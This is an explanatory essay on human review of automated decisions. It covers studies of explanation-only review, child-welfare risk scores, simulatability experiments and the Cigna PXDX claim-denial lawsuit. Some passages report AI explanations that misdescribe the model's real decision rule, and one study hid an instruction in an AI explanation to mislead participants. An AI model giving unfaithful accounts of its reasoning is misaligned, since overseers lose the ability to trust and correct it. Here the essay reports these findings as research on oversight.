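*PIXAL* (Montambault, Brumar and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with six analysts, five at a car insurer and one in health care, whose work includes finding unusual patterns in data and explaining them to managers. None felt comfortable reporting an algorithm's results without inspecting them first. They said an algorithm doesn't account for business context, so it may flag something that is statistically unusual but normal for the business.

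Their managers, however, had no use for individual data points and wanted an explanation in business terms. The analysts, who wouldn't rely on an unchecked result themselves, wrote the explanations their managers relied on. This is reasonable if an analyst has looked at the data, but if software replaced the analyst, the manager could get a very similar report that nobody had checked.

*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) reports interviews with staff who work with software that closes money-laundering alerts by itself. An investigator who closes an alert writes a comment explaining why, but the model records only a score. That isn't enough for auditors, or for investigators who later need the closed alert in another case. A capacity planner said that "all the reasoning behind actions taken with alerts is important". A written explanation would help an auditor understand the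 closure, but an auditor who read only the explanation could miss a wrong closure for the same reasons as anyone else doing explanation-only review.

The people who handle alerts may not be checking the model. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) describes anti-money-laundering analysts who generally don't concern themselves with the quality of the model's output, because separate quality-assurance analysts do that.

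### Screeners who liked the list of factors

Child-welfare screeners decide whether a report of possible abuse should lead to an investigation. Zytek, Liu and colleagues (*Sibyl*, 2021) worked with 19 screeners in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk score. The score runs from 1 to 20 and reflects how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years. Teams of screeners spent five to ten minutes on each case, mostly reviewing the details.

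The researchers first gave three teams past cases, with the details and the score but no explanation. The teams tended to disregard the score when it clashed with their own view. One team warned that it could be dangerous for "people just looking at the number". The screeners wanted to know how the model had reached its score.

Zytek and colleagues built a tool with several kinds of explanation, and 13 screeners tried it on seven cases, with a written description of the suspected abuse available throughout. The screeners marked the list of factors behind the score as helpful in 67 of 73 case analyses (91.8%). They marked a page for trying out changes to the factors as helpful in 16.4%, and none chose the page showing which factors mattered most to the model overall.

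The 91.8% measures how much the screeners liked the list. Zytek and colleagues did not test whether the list improved decisions, and could not have done so with these cases, because they had generated the factor values artificially and had no real outcomes to compare the decisions with.

The screeners' comments suggest how they used the list. They most often said they trusted a score because it matched their own intuition. They sometimes distrusted a score because the model had missed something important, such as that the matter belonged with the police. One noticed that the tool's information didn't match the referral, a mismatch that the artificial factor values may have caused. Screeners could make these objections because they had read the description.

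A participant also noticed that missing birth dates for two parents had lowered the risk score, "which I can't imagine is protective". This objection didn't depend on the description.

Twelve data and social scientists with no screening experience also tried the tool. They said they had used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One wrote, "No idea what is going on in this case description", and deferred to the model completely. For that person, the description was little better than none. Experienced screeners might rely on the model in the same way without the description, but the study didn't test that.

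### When a fault made the scores wrong

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses records of what child-welfare workers did with wrong scores. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a similar score for its hotline workers. The workers also had the caller's account and the county's records on the family, but no explanation of the score. For the highest predicted risks, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation.

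A software fault then gave the model some wrong inputs, often zeros where the records had other values. Many scores stayed close to their correct values, but some were far off, and some cases wrongly gained or lost the mandatory label.

When a case was labelled mandatory, workers sent it for investigation 66% of the time. When it had that label only because of the fault, they did so 57% of the time. So they overrode 43% of the wrong labels and somewhat less than 34% of the correct ones, a gap of more than 9 points. This gap isn't quite discrimination as the term is used for other experiments, because a family with a wrong label might still have needed an investigation.

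The workers did better when a score was too low. Among cases that showed a score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the score should have been higher, and about 30% otherwise. They seem to have chosen well, since investigation led to services for the family in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the others. Cases that should have had the mandatory label went to investigation at about the same rate however low the displayed score was, even when the predicted risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

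This doesn't show that anyone noticed the fault, because a worker who ignored the score and judged from the call and the records would have produced much the same pattern. But workers didn't ignore the score entirely. Among cases whose correctly calculated score met the mandatory threshold, the share sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71% after the county introduced the tool. Workers probably weighed the score against what they knew about the family, without realising that anything was broken.

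De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the calls and records was a key reason for the good results. The family's history was still correct in those sources, and the workers had learned to judge cases without a score. The researchers also say that if the screen had listed the factor values, workers might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

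In explanation-only review, workers would have had no records to open, and a line such as "previous referrals: 0" would not have stood out in a single family's case. Someone might eventually have noticed that too many families had zeros, but too late for the early cases.

### Opinions and actions

A prediction can change what people recommend even when they learn nothing new about the case. In *Forecasting Attacker Actions using Alert-driven Attack Graphs*, Băbălău and Nadeem (2024) showed six security analysts a diagram of an attacker scanning a machine. All six recommended scanning the machine for weaknesses, closing unnecessary ports and making sure its software was up to date. When the researchers added a forecast giving an 87.5% probability that the attacker would tamper with data next, the analysts recommended isolating the machine and checking whether anyone had changed sensitive data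 on it.

The analysts were more willing to act when the stated probability was higher. But in tests, the best version of the forecasting method had the right kind of step among its top three guesses for only 58% of the most severe steps. The analysts were also describing, in a half-hour interview, what they would do in a hypothetical attack. At work they might have checked the logs before disconnecting a machine, and one did plan to check them for signs of what the forecast described.

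Montambault and colleagues found that analysts can approve of a tool and still work poorly with it. Analysts said an early prototype of the team's tool, which let users steer the algorithm as it ran, met all the requirements from the interviews. But when they used it, they sometimes made rushed and incorrect choices, or steered the algorithm towards a cause they already suspected. The researchers dropped that design. Three analysts then watched a demonstration of the final version and praised it, but the study did not measure how well they could work with it. One said of the tool's findings, "I trust them more knowing that I can easily check". That trust might not last if the analyst could not check them.

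### Three months of reading full conversations

Most of these interviews took an hour or less, but for *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used. Each tutor had to read at least five complete conversations a week and comment on how the assistant had behaved. Because the tutors saw the whole case rather than a short explanation, the study is mainly useful for understanding the burden of full review.

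The tutors found the work repetitive and the conversations too long. One compared it to a chore, and another reached the point of not wanting "to read it anymore". But their main complaint was that they couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect on the assistant, which the researchers updated only once, in week nine. One tutor called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". A shorter view would have reduced the reading without showing the tutors whether their comments had any effect.

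In the same week, the researchers added a filter to the review screen that let tutors choose conversations by features such as length. Seven of the eight tutors valued the filter, and it made the work more interesting. An organisation using it would still need a random audit sample to estimate how often the assistant makes mistakes.

What the tutors wanted changed with what they had tried. At the first workshop, none of them said the task needed contact with other tutors. After trying a feature for sharing conversations, they said it created a sense of community and wanted to extend it to students. Yet in the questionnaires, all but one rated the task as equally or less sociable than before. Faas and colleagues suspect that the feature made tutors notice what had been missing. Analysts who have always had the file may also find it hard to predict how they would work without it.

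### What a few interviews can establish

Suppose one analyst in five finds the explanations misleading. The chance that a study of five randomly chosen analysts includes nobody with this view is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With eight analysts, it is 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

| Interviews | Chance of missing a view held by half of analysts | Held by one in five | Held by one in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 51% | 86% |
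| 5 | 3% | 33% | 77% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 17% | 66% |
| 15 | less than 0.1% | 4% | 46% |

A few interviews are good for finding common problems. Warren and colleagues needed only five people thinking aloud to discover that participants in their fact-checking task often skipped the AI's explanation. Finding rare problems takes many more people. To have a 95% chance of hearing a view at least once, an interviewer needs 14 people if one in five hold it and 59 if one in 20 do.

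Researchers often stop when new interviews no longer raise new themes. Okada and colleagues stopped at 15 because nothing new came up after the 14th. This is a sensible way to collect the main concerns, but the table shows that 15 interviews would miss a view held by one practitioner in 20 almost half the time.

The calculation also assumes that people who hold a view will mention it. If only half of them do, the chance that eight interviews miss a view held by one in five people rises from 17% to 43%. Finally, the calculation assumes that the interviewees are independent. Băbălău and Nadeem's six analysts all worked for one company, and Zytek and colleagues questioned their screeners in groups, where one person's answer can influence the next person's.

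Small samples are even weaker evidence of how common a view is. None of the six analysts Montambault and colleagues interviewed would report a result without inspecting it. But if 39% of all such analysts would, a random sample of six would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. If one of eight interviewed tutors makes a complaint, the share of all tutors who would make it could plausibly be from under 1% to about 53%.

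More interviews would narrow these ranges, but they couldn't measure how often analysts catch wrong predictions. An analyst who has accepted a wrong prediction usually doesn't know it, so can't report it. If Bono had only interviewed the analysts in the phishing trial, those who missed the planted email could truthfully have said they hadn't noticed any problems.

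## What reviewers learn when they never see the case

An analyst who accepts a wrong prediction and never finds out it was wrong can't learn from the mistake. Someone who reads hundreds of explanations will still learn something from them. What they can learn depends on whether they want to judge a decision, predict what the system will do or understand the subject, because each requires different information.

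### Two hundred denials

Suppose a lender requires an income of at least $2,000 a month. Its system reads each applicant's payslips and denies anyone who earns less. An analyst reviews 200 denials without seeing the files, and every screen shows "deny: income below threshold". In 170 cases the applicant does earn too little. The other 30 applicants have two part-time jobs, and the system has read only one payslip for each. One of them earns $1,300 a month from a café and $1,100 from a school, but the system recorded only the $1,300.

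After 200 screens, the analyst knows the lender's rule but can't pick out the 30 wrong denials, because their screens look like all the others. To judge a decision, the analyst needs a fact to compare with the explanation, in this case the second payslip. Adding the recorded income of $1,300 to the screen wouldn't help, since it is below the threshold.

To predict the system's decisions, the analyst needs examples of its inputs and outputs. They have the outputs, but only the system's description of the inputs. From these they can tell that it will deny someone with a recorded income of $1,300, but not that it will deny someone with payslips for $1,300 and $1,100. They also see only denials, so they don't know whether the system approves some people below the threshold.

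To learn about loan repayment, the analyst would have to find out which borrowers repaid. Even the full file can't show whether people the lender turned away would have repaid.

### Predicting the system on new cases

Researchers call a model "simulatable" if people can predict its output on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people do this. Their 32 participants were students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In the main test, each student studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on new cases. The student then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and tried again. Hase and Bansal balanced cases the model got right with cases it got wrong, so students couldn't do well just by giving the true answer. In a second test, students predicted the model's output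 on altered versions of cases it had already explained.

Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted the model's output 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% of the time on whether a person earned more than $50,000. LIME's factor weights raised accuracy on the income task by 11 points. Showing the most similar known case raised accuracy on altered cases by almost 10 points. These were the only statistically significant gains among 20 comparisons of five explanation methods, and chance alone would produce about one such gain. Students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped them with the altered cases.

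Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave people more time and let them experiment. In 90-minute sessions, participants guessed whether a model had labelled a hotel review genuine or fake. They then edited the review to make the model less confident, and watched its answer change as they typed. Some saw highlighted words during practice, but nobody saw them in the test. People who had practised with a simple model's word weights guessed its label correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who hadn't.

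The word weights did help with editing. In the test, people who had practised with them lowered the model's confidence by an average of 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 for the others. With a more complex model, standard explanations of single predictions did not help, but a general list of cue words and weights did. The researchers took this list from a simpler model trained to imitate the complex one. An organisation that wants reviewers to understand its system may therefore do better to describe the system as a whole than to rely on what reviewers learn from individual explanations.

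Written explanations can make people feel that they understand a model much better than they do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a changed version of the question. Adding GPT-4's explanation raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance, but their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate how a plausible detail can lead people away from a correct first guess.

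The results look better when other AI models make the predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models on tasks such as judging from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models had to predict the answer for a similar patient whose profile differed in at most two details. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

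(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If a predictor is right 80% of the time without an explanation and 84% with it, the explanation has added 4 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 20% of the possible improvement. For the 18 models, this figure ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' explanations of their own answers also helped more than explanations of the same answers written by other models, even when the other models were stronger. So models' accounts of their own decisions carry some information about how they will behave.

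But about 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It chose not to steer, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model steered into the men. Someone who read only the first explanation would have learned a rule the model doesn't follow.

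AI predictors are also doubtful substitutes for people. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave AI predictors only the task and the category names, with no examples or explanations. On several sets of texts, the predictors matched the tested model more than 70% of the time, even though the model was wrong on half of the test cases. They seem mostly to have solved the task themselves and made some of the same mistakes as the model. Adding explanations changed little. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations raised the accuracy of AI judges by 15 to 31 points and that of people by two. Part of that gap may exist because the AI judges could decline to guess.

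Training a model to explain itself doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from models trained this way helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. There may also be no stable rule to learn, since a language model can give different answers and different explanations when it runs twice on the same input (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026).

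In nearly all of these experiments, the people making predictions could see the original input as well as the explanation. Arora and colleagues do mention a study by Treviso and Martins in which people tried to work out a model's output from explanations alone, with some success. But a reviewer already has that output on screen and needs to know how the system will treat the next applicant with two payslips.

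### Learning about food from an AI

In their experiments, Gajos and Mamykina had people compare two meals and measured how much those people learned about nutrition. Each session covered eight facts, with three questions on each. The first tested what participants already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested them again without help. Learning is the improvement from the first question to the third, divided by the improvement that was possible, so someone who goes from 50% right to 67% scores 0.34.

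Each experiment compared one kind of AI help with two kinds of feedback that came after the participant had answered.

| AI help on the second question | Learning with AI help | Learning when told only "right" or "wrong" | Learning when told "right" or "wrong" and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation at the start | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
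| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's answers while they had it. But when the help included a recommendation, people learned no more than those who were told only whether their answers were right or wrong. People who got an explanation and had to work out the answer themselves learned significantly more than the right-or-wrong group. The effect was fairly small (*r* = 0.23, where 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium), but Gajos and Mamykina found it again when they repeated the experiment with new participants. It was stronger among people who enjoy mental effort (0.39, compared with 0.26 for the rest).

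Some of the difference may come from the screen layout, because green arrows pointed to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended answer in the other two. The sessions took only about six minutes, so nobody knows how long the learning lasted.

Explanation-only review resembles the first row of the table, but without the meals. People in the third row learned by applying a fact worth learning to two meals they could see. An explanation such as "income below threshold" describes the lender's policy, so even a reviewer who studied it closely would learn nothing about who repays.

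The last column suggests a better way to teach reviewers. In all three experiments, people learned when they judged a case first and then heard the right answer with a reason. An organisation could train reviewers this way on old cases whose outcomes it knows, if it lets them see the files.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested what people learn when a system gives a correct answer with a wrong explanation. The researchers asked 160 people to sort photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. Everyone read a description of the three styles, sorted six buildings alone, then 12 more with or without help, then another six alone. The help came from GPT-4o, whose labels were always correct. For one group, the researchers had it describe features of a different style from the one it named.

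| Help with the 12 buildings | Accuracy with help | Accuracy alone afterwards | Change since the first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points |
| Label | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points |
| Label and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points |
| Label and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points |

The paper concludes that wrong explanations impair people's ability to do the task afterwards, but its results don't show this. People who read wrong explanations got better at the task. They finished 9 points behind those who read correct ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.085), and they were already nearly 7 points behind in the first test.

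Other measures give stronger evidence of harm. While the help was on the screen, people with wrong explanations were significantly less accurate than people with correct ones. Afterwards, when participants described the three styles in their own words, those who had read wrong explanations scored 55 out of 100, significantly lower than the 62 scored by those who had seen only labels, but not significantly lower than the 60 scored by those who had read correct explanations. So wrong explanations seem to have made people worse at describing the styles than labels alone would have, even though they could sort buildings better than before.

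Participants probably learned to sort from the photographs, since 12 correctly labelled buildings are useful examples whatever the accompanying text. This may also be why a label alone taught people something here, while a recommendation taught them nothing about nutrition. Knowing that one meal has more fat than another doesn't reveal which ingredient is responsible. In explanation-only review, reviewers would have no photographs, so if the description were wrong, they would have nothing else to learn from.

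### Ten examples of a fake hotel review

Some tasks are hard to learn even when people see the case, the explanation and the true answer. People are poor at spotting fake hotel reviews, while models trained on a standard collection of them are right more than 85% of the time. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2022), in *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers*, tried to teach some of this skill to 100 people. Each person judged ten reviews, then took a ten-review tutorial that showed the true answer, the model's prediction and an explanation. Afterward they judged the first ten again, once without help and once with explanations but no predictions.

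Across four types of explanation, people averaged 5.5 of the ten right both before and after the tutorial, and 6.6 with explanations on the screen. The second test may slightly understate what they learned, because it reminded them of their earlier answers and they may have stuck to them. Still, the explanations clearly helped more when people could see them while answering than when people had only studied them beforehand.

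An earlier and larger experiment found a small benefit from tutorials. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, gave 400 people one of five tutorials and 80 people none. After a tutorial, people were right about 60% of the time. They did better than the group without training, but which group people were in accounted for only 3.3% of the variation in their scores. Nearly three quarters of those who took a tutorial called it useful. In a second experiment, another 480 people took a tutorial, and most of them then had help on the screen. Accuracy reached about 70% with the better kinds of help, and the type of help accounted for 23% of the variation.

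Lai and colleagues also watched 16 engineering students think aloud. All 12 who had studied examples were confused about why the software had highlighted particular words, and seven of them simply memorised words. One recited that "my husband", "I" and "Chicago" meant a fake review, but couldn't see why. "Chicago" is a clue because people who invent a hotel stay tend to name the city rather than particular places in it. A student who knows only that "Chicago" is suspicious won't know what to look for in reviews of hotels in Boston.

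Like the lender's analyst, these students had learned the system's rule but not when it fails. They had at least read the reviews, though, so they could notice a genuine one that mentioned Chicago.

People also learn nothing from an explanation they don't read. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* describes a test in which the researchers hid an instruction inside an explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who saw that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. The researchers admit that they hid it too well, and it appeared where the AI agreed with the participants' earlier choice. But across the whole study, people spent less than five seconds on 44.8% of the AI's suggestions. They may read more closely when the explanation is the only text on the screen, but probably not after seeing the same one, such as "income below threshold", hundreds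 of times.

### What happens to skill

Losing a skill takes months or years. These experiments lasted two hours at most and mostly used novices, so they can't show how quickly an experienced analyst would get worse at reading files after moving to explanation-only review. But they give some reason to worry about new staff. An experienced fraud analyst has read thousands of payment records and knows what ordinary customers do, so they can recognise a silly factor in an explanation. Someone who starts with the short screen never builds up that knowledge, and may end up like the novice who tried the child-welfare tool and deferred to the model completely.

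If reviewers need experience with full files to judge explanations well, explanation-only review would work best in its first years, while the reviewers still have that experience. An early trial with experienced staff would then overstate how well it works later. Over time, the organisation would also have fewer people able to do a full review when someone escalates a case.

Reviewers also need to hear how their decisions turned out, and many don't. The university tutors, for example, couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect on the learning assistant. Without that feedback, long experience may mostly make reviewers faster and more confident rather than more accurate. An organisation could check for this by giving reviewers a few full files with known answers every few months and comparing their scores over time.

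### Verdicts that repeat the system's mistakes

Organisations often store reviewers' verdicts as *labels*, or records of the right answer, and use them to measure the system's accuracy and train its next version. Both uses assume that the reviewer reached the verdict independently of the system, but in explanation-only review the reviewer sees only the system's prediction and explanation.

The analyst at the lender upholds all 200 denials, so the system's measured accuracy on these cases is 100%, when its true accuracy is 85%. Suppose an engineer then repairs the system so that it reads every payslip, and the repaired version approves the 30 applicants with two jobs. When the lender tests both versions against the analyst's stored labels, the faulty one scores 100% and the repaired one 85%, so the lender keeps the faulty version.

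Retraining can make the problem worse. The labels now list 30 people with two payslips as "correctly denied". A new model trained on these files may start to treat a second payslip as a reason to deny, turning a reading error into a rule. Unlike the scattered mistakes in document search, these 30 errors are all in the same direction, and reviewing more cases from the same screen adds more of them.

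In the fact-checking experiment by Irons and colleagues, about 30% of the table entries were wrong. People who had only an explanation rejected 13.5% of all entries, while people who could open the article rejected 28.5%. An organisation that used the first group's verdicts as labels would have estimated the error rate at less than half its true value.

A rejection was much better evidence than an acceptance. The explanation-only group's catch rate and false alarm rate imply that about 90% of the entries that group rejected were wrong, as were about 21% of those it accepted, compared with about 11% of the entries accepted by people with the article. This makes sense because someone who rejects an explanation has usually noticed a problem with it, whereas someone who accepts it may have added no information of their own. An organisation might therefore keep the rejections for retraining and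 be wary of the acceptances. But not all reviewers reject so carefully. The better quick reviewer in the earlier worked example rejects 30 wrong decisions and 190 right ones, so most of those rejections would be bad labels.

If the organisation knows its reviewers' catch rate *c* and false alarm rate *f*, it can correct the estimated error rate. Reviewers reject a share *r* = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f* of all decisions, where *e* is the true error rate. Solving for *e* gives

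*e* = (*r* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

For the explanation-only group, this is (0.135 − 0.02) / (0.41 − 0.02), or about 0.3, which is the true figure. The denominator is discrimination. When it is close to zero, a small error in the measured rates produces a large error in the answer, and when it is zero, the verdicts contain no information about how often the system is wrong.

The correction also needs an up-to-date catch rate measured against independent labels, for instance from an audit sample. The correction gives only a total, so it can't identify the 30 applicants or supply better labels for retraining. At the least, the organisation should record with each verdict whether the reviewer had opened the file, so that engineers can leave out labels that merely repeat the system's own account.

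## Insurance denials signed without opening the file, and what the law asks of a reviewer

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna were approving claim denials without opening the patients' files. Their article, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees. It described software that checked claims against a list of which tests go with which illnesses.

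### A $350 blood test

In 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, which a blood test confirmed. Cigna, which managed his company's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill because it judged the test not "medically necessary". A medical director, one of the doctors Cigna employs to review claims, had signed the denial letter.

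Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former executives told ProPublica that a nurse usually screens the claim before a medical director reviews it, and that processing a denial can cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna had found it less expensive to pay for cheap tests than to deny the claims.

Cigna's system, PXDX (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), removed most of that cost. According to ProPublica's sources, it worked like this:

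1. Staff drew up a list of tests and procedures, with the illnesses for which Cigna would pay for each.
2. Software compared the procedure on a claim with the diagnosis on the same claim.
3. If the two matched, Cigna paid automatically.
4. If they didn't, the software put the claim in a batch for a medical director, who signed the denials together.

A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing a batch of 50 denials took about ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, the company's doctors used a system called PXDX to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, long enough to read five words at 250 words per minute. All the denials together took about 100 hours.

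### What the doctors could see

Cigna disputes this account. The company told ProPublica that the claim that PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them was "incorrect", and that it had built the system to pay for routine screenings faster. In the court filing *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna's lawyers wrote that medical directors approved a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information from the claim. They also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate.

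Even in Cigna's version, the doctors saw very little of the case. With the diagnosis code and the policy, they could check whether the software applied its rule correctly, but not whether the rule suited the patient. Van Terheyden's doctor had ordered the test because of the bone pain, a fact left out of what the reviewer saw. A reviewer would have needed the medical record to judge that reason.

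If the former employees are right, the doctors had even less to go on than in explanation-only review. PXDX was a matching rule, so the reason for every denial was that the procedure and diagnosis weren't paired on its list. The doctor got no explanation of why a particular patient's test was unnecessary. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic information such as race and gender.

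### Why Cigna didn't read the files

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed PXDX, defended it to ProPublica by saying that reviewing each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors. At six minutes per file, as in the earlier worked example, reviewing the 300,000 denials would have taken 30,000 hours, or about 86 doctors working full time for two months. Muney also argued that everyone gains when insurers turn down unneeded care and health costs fall.

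Doctors use autonomic nervous system testing to look for nerve damage, for instance from diabetes, and in 2014 Cigna paid every claim for it without review. According to a presentation at Cigna that year, adding the test to the PXDX list would produce an estimated 17,800-plus denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Cigna then added it. If an ordinary denial costs $200 to process, denying the same claims that way would cost about $3.6 million, more than it would save. So the realistic alternative to denying these claims in bulk was to pay them all.

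The cost argument holds only for correct denials, where Cigna would otherwise have wasted the money. Cigna estimated in one document that 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. If wrongly refused patients appeal at that rate and always win, wrongly denying a $350 claim still saves Cigna about $332 on average, before the cost of handling appeals. The shop in the payment example has a reason to find its mistakes, because it loses a sale when it turns away a good customer, whereas an insurer that looks for wrong denials like van Terheyden's has to pay more claims.

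Cigna says it passed any savings on to its clients, many of them employers that pay for their staff's care. If so, the client gains from a wrong denial and the patient still pays the bill.

Every month, medical directors received a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PXDX cases. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter had rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. A doctor who opened a file would clear fewer cases, and the scorecard would not show the benefit of catching a mistake unless it also counted mistakes. Lijo's example of the two analysts has the same problem, because the one who corrects nothing looks better when only time is measured.

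The scorecards' influence on the doctors is unknown. Cigna complained that the article portrayed its doctors as having incentives to deny care, and ProPublica answered in a follow-up that it had made no such claim. The documents show that Cigna measured speed, which is weaker evidence of influence than a bonus for speed would be.

We also can't learn from PXDX whether a better screen would have helped, because a reviewer with time to read only five words can't use factor weights, a paragraph of reasons or a button that opens the file. The published figures count only the denials the doctors signed, so nobody can calculate how often the doctors stopped a wrong denial. To test a better screen, Cigna would have had to give its doctors time to read it and compare their decisions with those of doctors who had the records.

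### What appeals can and can't catch

Cigna's defenders point out that patients can appeal. An appeal is like escalation, except that the patient decides which cases deserve a full review. Patients know facts that a reviewer's short screen leaves out, just as the applicant with two part-time jobs knows about the second payslip and the customer who ordered the camera knows about the December parcel.

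Van Terheyden appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. The doctor's letter cited the lack of any earlier vitamin D deficiency in Van Terheyden's records, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Reviewing more of the case therefore didn't guarantee a sensible decision. He then asked for an external review, which his plan allowed. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his medical record and found the test "medically necessary and appropriate", and Cigna paid.

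Few patients would have gone that far over $350, and even fewer are physicians. After ProPublica's article, the chair of the US House committee on energy and commerce wrote to Cigna about its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for people covered by the government's Medicare program. Patients appealed about one in five of Cigna's refusals to authorise a procedure, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. She wrote that if the figures were similar for Cigna's other plans, PXDX was making people pay for care their insurance should have covered.

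Reversal rates on appeal are a poor guide to how many denials are wrong. Suppose patients had appealed 5% of the 300,000 PXDX denials and won 80% of the time. Cigna would have reversed 12,000 denials, or 4%. The error rate would then be between 4%, if all the patients who didn't appeal were rightly refused, and 99%, if all of them were wrongly refused. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which suggests that the rate is well below 80%, but it would be higher if some patients with strong cases were discouraged from appealing. A successful appeal may also rest on information that the insurer didn't have the first time, which is how Cigna's lawyers describe reversals.

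An audit sample would narrow the range much more. If doctors reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen denials with the full records, they could estimate the share that were wrong to within about 3 percentage points. At six minutes per denial, the audit would take 100 hours, about as long as Cigna's doctors spent signing all 300,000 denials.

### The lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*), seeking to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied in the same way. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PXDX is an "algorithm" but admits using it to decide whether certain services are medically necessary.

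Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case go ahead on 31 March 2025. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the health plans required a medical director to decide on medical necessity. Cigna argued that it met this requirement because its doctors used the software. Drozd said this reading, which would let software make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with the plan's plain language, and he rejected it.

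That sentence bears directly on quick reviews, but Drozd was interpreting the wording of these particular plans, and a plan that didn't promise a doctor's decision might lead to a different result. At that stage of the case, he was also deciding only whether the patients had a plausible claim, so he did not decide how Cigna's doctors actually worked.

Cigna won on other points. Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. He also dismissed three of the six patients from the suit. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) reports that a Cigna medical officer had sworn that PXDX played no part in their denials, and the three offered no evidence against this. It seems a patient can't reliably tell from a denial letter which process produced it. The surviving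 claims are that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, and that it broke California's unfair competition law.

By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses. In *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked the court for a new timetable. The patients would file their argument for a class action by 29 October 2026, Cigna would respond by 11 January 2027, and the patients would reply in March. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case, *Snyder v. Cigna*, is under way in Connecticut and shares witnesses with this one. The documents and testimony may eventually show what the doctors' screens displayed and how long the doctors spent on each claim.

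### A decision "based solely on automated processing"

Drozd had to interpret a promise in an insurance plan. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) raises a similar question for many kinds of decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may make such decisions only when a contract with the person requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

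The text doesn't define "solely" or list what a human reviewer has to see. From the wording alone, an organisation could argue that a decision isn't solely automated if a person reads an explanation and has the power to reject the result.

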